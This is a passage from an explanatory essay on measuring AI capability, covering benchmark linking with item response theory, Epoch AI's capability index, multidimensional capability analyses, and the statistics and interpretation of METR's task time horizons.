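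That result should worry anyone who reads trends from linked AI benchmarks. If the chance of completing each step of a task follows the same logistic curve, the chance of completing ten independent steps is that curve raised to the tenth power. Newer benchmarks probably contain longer tasks than older ones, so their curves may have different shapes. It is hard to predict which way the error would bend the AI trend, because that depends on how the shapes change and which models the benchmarks share.

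The problem remains even when the model assumes equal slopes. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* used a Rasch model, which makes that assumption, on maths tests for grades 3 to 7 and found that the gaps between grades looked much larger when the linking questions came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one.

### How far to trust the ECI's gaps

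Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It notes that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. It also says that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress, but this is true only if the gaps between scores are right.

The claim depends on an explicit assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a model's score rises roughly in proportion to its capability, except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard for it. Outside those extremes, equal gains in score are therefore treated as equal gains in capability. This is reasonable only to the extent that benchmarks tend to spread their items evenly across levels of difficulty.

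People's impressions don't clearly support the gaps on the scale. In an analysis that included older models, the study put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the second jump is about 1.6 times the first. Yet many people found the second jump less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made it feel smaller, or that sparse data on older models distorted the fit. A third possibility is that the scale stretches the upper end. Taking logarithms of the three estimates makes the two jumps almost exactly equal, and the predicted scores would stay the same if the curves were redrawn to fit the new scale.

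Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks, so a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of the ECI. This correlation is weak evidence about the gaps between models, because numbers that follow a bell curve have a correlation of 0.98 with their own ranks, and numbers from a heavily skewed exponential distribution still have one of 0.87. Ranks would also be a poor measure of progress, because a company could appear to progress faster by splitting one big release into a hundred small ones.

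Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable one would change the gaps between particular models but leave the broad trend much the same. The logic of linking supports this. If all benchmarks have the same true shape and slope and are evenly spaced, a wrong curve distorts the distance from each benchmark to the next by a similar factor. Over a long chain, this is little more than a change of unit. The argument fails if the shape drifts as benchmarks get harder, as in the school simulations, because the factor then drifts too. Lewis's doubts about the ECI's long-run trend, including its disputed acceleration in 2024, are mostly about this kind of drift.

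### Stable rankings and a moving price index

Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reviews evidence from image recognition that model rankings carry over between datasets better than scores do. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size, and found the same ranking when they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

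Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models, which often combine many tasks. Adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard sorts two models, A and B, by their average rank on three tasks. A beats B on the first two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two models that are worse than both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's average rises to 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though A and B perform exactly as before.

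A study of AI prices tested what happens to a practical conclusion when the ranking holds and the gaps move. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, wanted to know how fast the price of AI falls at a constant level of quality. Newer models often cost about as much as the ones they replace but can do more, so tracking each model's own price misses most of the improvement. Zhu instead fitted an equation to the posted prices of several hundred models:

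log price = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

The month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. The capability estimates come from 4,605 benchmark scores and a logistic equation much like the ECI's. Ten *anchor* benchmarks link older models to newer ones on this scale. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years, and six showed such signs. Training exposure could cause this, but so could other differences between the years.

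Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The new ranking of 496 models correlated at 0.998 with the old one. The table shows the estimated yearly fall in the log price per token from January 2025 to July 2026, under three ways of handling the uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
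| Random draws of plausible capabilities (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Shrinking uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Taking the estimates at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the bottom row, prices fell by about 59% a year on one scale and 32% on the other. The models' average gain in capability was nearly the same on both, at about 1.5 standard deviations. But β, the rise in log price associated with one standard deviation of capability, was 1.00 on the first scale and 0.48 on the second, so the same gain in capability corresponded to about half the rise in log price.

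The treatment that Zhu chose in advance does not establish a difference, since its interval includes zero. Zhu explains that this treatment draws capabilities without using the price data, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price, especially where the link is strongest. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. The exercise also doesn't confirm that the six benchmarks are faulty, because the list of six came from the same audit.

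The ranking also changed slightly. With 496 models, a correlation of 0.998 still means that a model typically moved about nine places, so some of the change in the index may come from small reorderings rather than from changes in the gaps between models. Zhu used a logistic equation throughout, so the choice of benchmarks changed the result even though the shape of the curve stayed the same.

One conclusion that partly holds up is that prices adjusted for capability fell faster than the 0.07 a year found by tracking each model's own price. The central estimates support it in all six versions. Under every treatment, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero with all ten anchors but includes zero when the six anchors are removed.

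## When capability has more than one dimension

The ECI and Zhu's price index both reduce each model to one number. Re-spacing the scale can't help if capability has more than one dimension.

Suppose model A has a coding ability of 2 and a visual ability of 0, and model B has the reverse. Each benchmark tests only one of these skills, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a model scores 88% if its ability in that skill is 2 and 50% if it is 0.

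| Mix of tests | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Three coding, one visual | 79% | 60% |
| Two of each | 69% | 69% |
| One coding, three visual | 60% | 79% |

The models swap places when the mix changes, although neither model has changed. Re-spacing the scale can't fix this, because it doesn't change the models' order. A single scale implies that the higher of two models has the higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the shape of the response curves. But A is better at coding and B is better at pictures, so any single scale must misrank them on one of the two. In the score equation, A's coding skill ends up in *u*, as if it were a quirk rather than a real ability.

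The mix also affects the apparent pace of progress. If A's successor gains one unit of coding ability and no visual ability, a scale that gives coding three-quarters of the weight shows a gain of 0.75, while one that gives it a quarter shows 0.25. Two models keep the same order under all positive weights only when one is better at everything, and even then the size of its lead depends on the weights.

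### Components, factors and the choice of axes

To find out how many skills a table of scores reflects, researchers look at which benchmark scores rise and fall together across models. In *principal component analysis* (PCA), the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

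*Factor analysis* starts from a claim about where scores come from:

score = λ<sub>1</sub> × skill 1 + λ<sub>2</sub> × skill 2 + a part specific to the benchmark

The *loadings* λ describe how strongly a benchmark depends on each skill. If two benchmarks share one skill, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a standardised scale, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce all such correlations. PCA has no separate term for the benchmark-specific part of each score, so its components can include luck and quirks of individual benchmarks.

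We can't determine from either method which skills are the real ones. In the example, we can describe each model by its *level*, the average of its coding and visual abilities, and its *lean*, half the difference between them. A has a level of 1 and a lean of +1, while B has a level of 1 and a lean of −1. Coding ability is level plus lean, and visual ability is level minus lean, so either pair of measures predicts exactly the same scores. Similarly, turning the grid on a map changes every town's coordinates without moving any town. Statisticians call this change of axes *rotation*. More data of the same kind can't show which axes are right, so someone has to choose them by convention or from outside knowledge.

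### A general component and a Claude-like one

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a PCA on the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. He estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were similar (0.19 to 0.30), so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

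The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. It had positive weights on tests where a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of video, picture-based physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague of Burnham's looked at it and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

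PCA requires the products of the two components' corresponding weights to add up to zero, so if the first component has only positive weights, the second must have some negative ones. The negative weights therefore don't show that Anthropic gave up mathematical ability to get better agents. Filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated the similarity among Claude models, if many of the missing Claude scores were estimated from those of other Claude models.

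The ECI's own errors also suggest that capability has more than one dimension. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' actual scores with those its single-number equation predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

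Burnham describes two worlds that would produce a large general component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claude is strong at agentic coding but not exceptional at mathematics.

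### Letting the data choose the skills

*Multidimensional IRT* extends the one-ability models by giving each AI model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the formula is

chance of passing = σ(*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> − *b*)

In this version, enough of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. That is reasonable for a question that can be answered with either ability, but not for one that requires both reading a chart and doing algebra.

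*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit institute Ai2, fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 100 open-weight language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety, but the fitting procedure didn't have this information. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, and both appeared again each time the researchers repeated it.

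MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, had a correlation of 0.97 with the reasoning dimension. Six benchmarks built mainly around harmful requests had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension, ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary here. But BBQ, a common test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

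Another set of benchmarks may produce different dimensions, even if repeated runs on the first set produce the same ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, and found three clusters within safety alone: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of contextual harm. Together these accounted for 77% of the variation between models. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a benchmark that rewards refusal and one that penalises excessive refusal ranked models in opposite ways. Averaging the two scores would cancel much of the difference they measure between models.

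A single capability scale fits even less well when models are compared with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and not much better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The team that rebuilt the ECI with human test-takers therefore extended it to four skills and set a minimum expected score for each benchmark to account for guessing. Because the scores were so sparse, repeated runs at first produced different skill axes.

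The team added two assumptions so that the runs would give consistent results. It fixed the order of some human groups, so that an expert in a field, for example, is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill. It also built in a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. All ten runs then produced the same axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. The resulting model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version did.

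Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and both placements fitted the scores equally well. As of August 2026, the best models were probably ahead of the average person on abstract puzzles according to the six runs, but behind according to the four. The axis for older question-answering tests may also partly reflect when models came out, because those tests lack recent scores.

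### A general factor or a proxy for size

In *confirmatory* factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which items may depend on which factors, then test how well that structure reproduces the data. Fixing some loadings at zero removes much of the freedom to rotate the axes. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used this method on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They compared six structures on many random subsets of the questions.

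The table gives two measures for each structure. RMSEA measures how badly the structure reproduces the correlations between items, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
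| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors (*bifactor*) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on general ability and on a skill specific to the benchmark. It fits the correlations and predicts new answers well, while the most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly. The evidence for a general factor is fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence about how it works, because a structure in which general ability acts only through the benchmark skills does almost as well. Some flexible structures also fit well when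 the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit doesn't confirm that each benchmark has its own skill.

Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gave a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by the general factor. The researchers adjusted for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned, which may account for some of the reshuffling and could remove real differences in ability along with noise.

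The general factor also rose steadily with model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

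A factor can be real even if it is linked to model size, since larger models may be more capable. Here, size also left more than half of the differences unexplained. Kearns proposed a *structured capabilities model*, in which each hidden capability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder. The model also replaces the straight line between capability and score with a logistic curve that allows for guessing.

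With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The logistic version without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the new curve seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size. How one-dimensional a set of scores looks therefore depends partly on the assumed response curve. The percentages also depend on how the analyst rotates the axes.

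Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. For each task, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the omitted task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
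| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Both sets of capabilities predict the missing task much better than size alone does, which is evidence that they contain more information than size. The difference between the two sets is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task about the order of events. All 19 tasks come from the same multiple-choice collection, so predicting a missing one is easier than predicting a new kind of benchmark.

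### Rating the questions first

Another way to choose the axes is to define the skills before looking at any model's results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to 5 and above.

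GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The researchers call the rated collection ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

To estimate a model's ability on one dimension, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand, fit a logistic curve, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B's estimate for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40% but leave the estimate at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Adding other models to the study would not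 change the estimate either.

This deals with rotation, because each axis has a written definition, but it doesn't settle the spacing between levels. The researchers describe abilities as lying on a ratio scale, although the rubrics only put the levels in order. Estimates above 5 are also extrapolated, since the collection has no separate levels beyond that.

Weakness in one ability can also lower the estimate of another. Suppose a question has a demand of 4 for mathematical knowledge and 3 for natural science. A model that is strong in mathematics but knows little science may fail it, which lowers the estimate of its mathematical knowledge.

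The researchers tested the ratings by training a predictor for each of 15 models to forecast, from the demand levels, which questions the model would answer correctly. The average AUC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. Predictors using only six of the dimensions were about as accurate, so 18 separate abilities aren't needed to explain the data.

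### When one number is enough

A single number predicts most benchmark scores well, despite some misfits. The ECI's equation explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* found median rank correlations among 15 benchmarks of 0.79 within the same domain and 0.68 across different domains, such as mathematics and coding.

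Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher when the models span many years. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models from the same year, but the average of each rises by one standard deviation a year. Across five years of models, their correlation would be 0.67. A correlation like 0.68 could therefore appear even if the two skills were unrelated among models from the same year.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tests more directly whether an extra dimension improves prediction. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted IRT once with a single shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then predicted held-out answers. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. For a refusal benchmark paired with one for excessive refusal, the gain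 was 0.062. A single ability therefore predicts answers almost as well as two when the benchmarks test reasoning and knowledge, but considerably worse when they test opposite tendencies.

Ai2's BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The nine-point gap doesn't measure the value of a second dimension, because the simpler method also ignores differences in difficulty between questions, which IRT with one ability would capture. For ranking models on held-out questions, the plain benchmark average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

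A single number is sensible for comparing models released several years apart, because the later one is usually better at nearly everything. It also needs far less data than a profile of four abilities, which is hard to estimate from scores as sparse as those behind the four-skill ECI. A profile is more useful for choosing between today's leading models for a particular job, or for judging whether AI has overtaken people.

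The profile depends on which benchmarks and models are sampled. If every benchmark tests code, no analysis of the scores can reveal visual skill. Analysis also can't reveal a skill on which all the sampled models are equal. A dimension may also reflect the format of a test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings across benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared stated subject did.

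New models can also change the dimensions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that two studies a few months apart found different factors in language models, and cites this as a reason to define the skills in advance. The patterns in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* were more stable, appearing in separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024.

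## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

One of ADeLe's 18 kinds of demand is how long a question would take a competent person. METR bases its scale on only that property. It times people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and reports the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called the model's *50% time horizon*.

Time horizons are measured in minutes rather than in units set by convention, such as a scale that fixes GPT-5 at 150. Minutes have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. The time humans take also measures each task's difficulty on an independent scale, so an uneven mix of tasks should not by itself distort the horizon.

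### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set had 66 single-step tasks lasting up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks lasting from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven research tasks lasting about eight hours each.

| Human time | Task |
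|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trades by writing code for graphics chips |

METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times they take when they succeed. If METR has no valid times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

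Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and α is the slope. This is the item response equation again, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from timing people instead of from the pattern of AI scores, and each AI model, rather than each benchmark, has its own slope. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

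Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve then gives these success rates:

| Human time | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

These are averages over tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How hard a particular task is for an AI model therefore depends on much besides how long it takes a human.

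### Where the tasks ran out

In the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take at least eight hours, up from 14. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

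The leading model at that point was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

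In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added tasks estimated to take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

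Choices in the analysis matter most for models near the top of the suite. METR (2026) tested several of these choices in a March note, mainly on Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later examined errors in the human times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | METR |
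| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | METR |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | METR |
| Correcting for random error in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

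The errors in human times can be large. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its experts' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if its time was overestimated.

A model's measured horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

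The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons. It moved by less than 10% in every version ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense, because an error that doubles every task's length also doubles every horizon and leaves the ratios between models unchanged.

### The link to the ECI

To give its capability units a more intuitive meaning, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared them with METR's horizons. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost in a straight line with capability, with an R² of 0.85. The fitted equation, in minutes, is

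horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

For the original GPT-4, with a capability score of 1.60, it gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 4. For GPT-5, with a score of 2.65, it gives about 3 hours, somewhat more than METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units or so. At the study's overall rate of 0.55 units a year, horizons would double about every four months.

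Single benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

So a chart of the ECI and a chart of horizons show largely the same information on different vertical axes, though the ECI rises steadily while horizons grow exponentially. The exponential function relating them is a change of scale that benchmark scores can't rule out, so the high R² is no reason to prefer the spacing of either.

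People are also tempted to use this link to convert new ECI values into horizons that nobody has measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### What the minutes add to the score

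Lewis found an even simpler equivalent in the percentage of METR's tasks that each model passes. The logarithm of the horizon is again close to a straight line when plotted against this percentage, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. A model's raw score therefore already contains most of the information that METR gets from curve-fitting, as one would expect when every model takes every task.

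The figure of 6 points comes from the range of task lengths in the suite. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is about 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly across that range, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, so a model would gain about 6 points each time its horizon doubled.

The human times would correct for a less even spread, which a percentage alone can't do. But they could have been useless if they had little relation to AI success. The relation is strong on the software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that it was weak when METR tried the method on tasks about understanding videos.

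The link between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI is not equally strong at all task lengths, however. METR's equation assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Over most of the range, difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

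With this correction, the curves predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method did on all twelve measures the researchers used. Much of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also estimates each AI model's latent ability directly. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's log horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. So METR's chart, on its usual logarithmic axis, is in effect a chart of latent ability labelled in minutes, and those labels are misleading in the flat region. The spacing between abilities still comes from a logistic curve, as in the ECI.

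### Why human time may exaggerate the gaps

Even a perfect conversion from human time to difficulty would leave open how much better a model with twice the horizon is. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them:

human time ∝ 10<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>

Lewis can recall an answer from the times table much faster than a child who still has to work it out. But Lewis might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a mathematics PhD student could answer quickly. Although these times differ by orders of magnitude, most people would hesitate to say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics.

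If the formula is right, a model whose capability rises at a constant rate will have a horizon that grows exponentially. Suppose it masters tasks one unit harder each year. Its horizon grows tenfold a year, but only because each extra unit of difficulty takes people ten times as long. The exponential growth would then come from how people's completion times rise with difficulty, and AI capability itself could be improving linearly.

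Research on people gives this some support. The times people take on many kinds of tests, from reaction tasks to untimed online questionnaires, roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and more able people seem to need a roughly constant fraction of the time others do. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on issues from METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

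But this evidence can't settle the matter, because psychologists' models of response times usually *define* difficulty and ability on a logarithmic scale of time. Their good fit shows that the scale is convenient, but not that equal steps on it are equal steps in ability. Lewis accepts that the math works either way and that the choice is partly interpretive.

The argument does expose a weakness in the claim that minutes are an objective unit, because a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of person. If maintainers were ten times as fast as contractors on every task, timing them instead would divide every horizon by ten without changing the trend. But suppose they were five times as fast on a one-hour task and twenty times as fast on a 16-hour one, finishing them in 12 and 48 minutes. A model that progressed from the first task to the second would have doubled its horizon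 four times if contractors were timed, but only twice if maintainers were.

ErnestScribbler raises a related worry that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

Lewis compares two successive models to test whether the horizon can be read literally as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade added more capability (426 minutes) than all earlier progress in AI (293 minutes), including the invention of language models and reasoning models.

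On a logarithmic scale, the same step looks ordinary. It is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The *Rosetta Stone* equation converts it to about 0.24 capability units, or about five months of progress at the average rate.

These two models are a fairly weak example. Lewis calculates that at 80% success, the step between them is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. On METR's private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the step roughly half as large as all earlier progress. The lower end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

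The argument also holds without this pair. On a linear scale, any model that more than doubles the previous horizon adds more than all earlier progress combined. At the current doubling time, that would happen about every four months. Lewis calculates that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and few people who used all three would describe the gaps that way.

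These conclusions could be right and intuition wrong. Human hearing and sight compress large differences in sound and light, and people may compress large differences in ability in the same way. Lewis takes this possibility seriously but notes that it would apply to human ability too. A child who went from times tables to a mathematics PhD would have improved by many orders of magnitude. An AI model could then be a thousand times better than the average expert and still fall far short of the best one. Dismissing intuition is also an awkward way to defend a measure whose appeal is that it is intuitive.

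### Hours as the thing employers buy

A better defence of the linear scale defines capability more narrowly, as the amount of paid work a model can take over. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that completes a 12-hour task saves them twice as much as one that completes a 6-hour task. Under that definition, minutes are a natural unit and the exponential trend is real.

This defence works for a single task but less well for a job. How much a longer horizon is worth depends on how long the job's tasks are. If a firm's tasks take a day or less, a model that moves from two-day tasks to four-day tasks gives it little beyond greater reliability on the short ones. At a 50% success rate, someone still has to find out which half of the work is wrong. Lewis thinks the connection between horizons and economic value is loose, and cites METR's own studies of developer productivity, which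 did not find gains nearly as large as the growth in horizons.

METR warns against several common misreadings of the figure. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for eight hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model can do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and need longer than someone who knows it well. Repeating a short task does not make it a long one either, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

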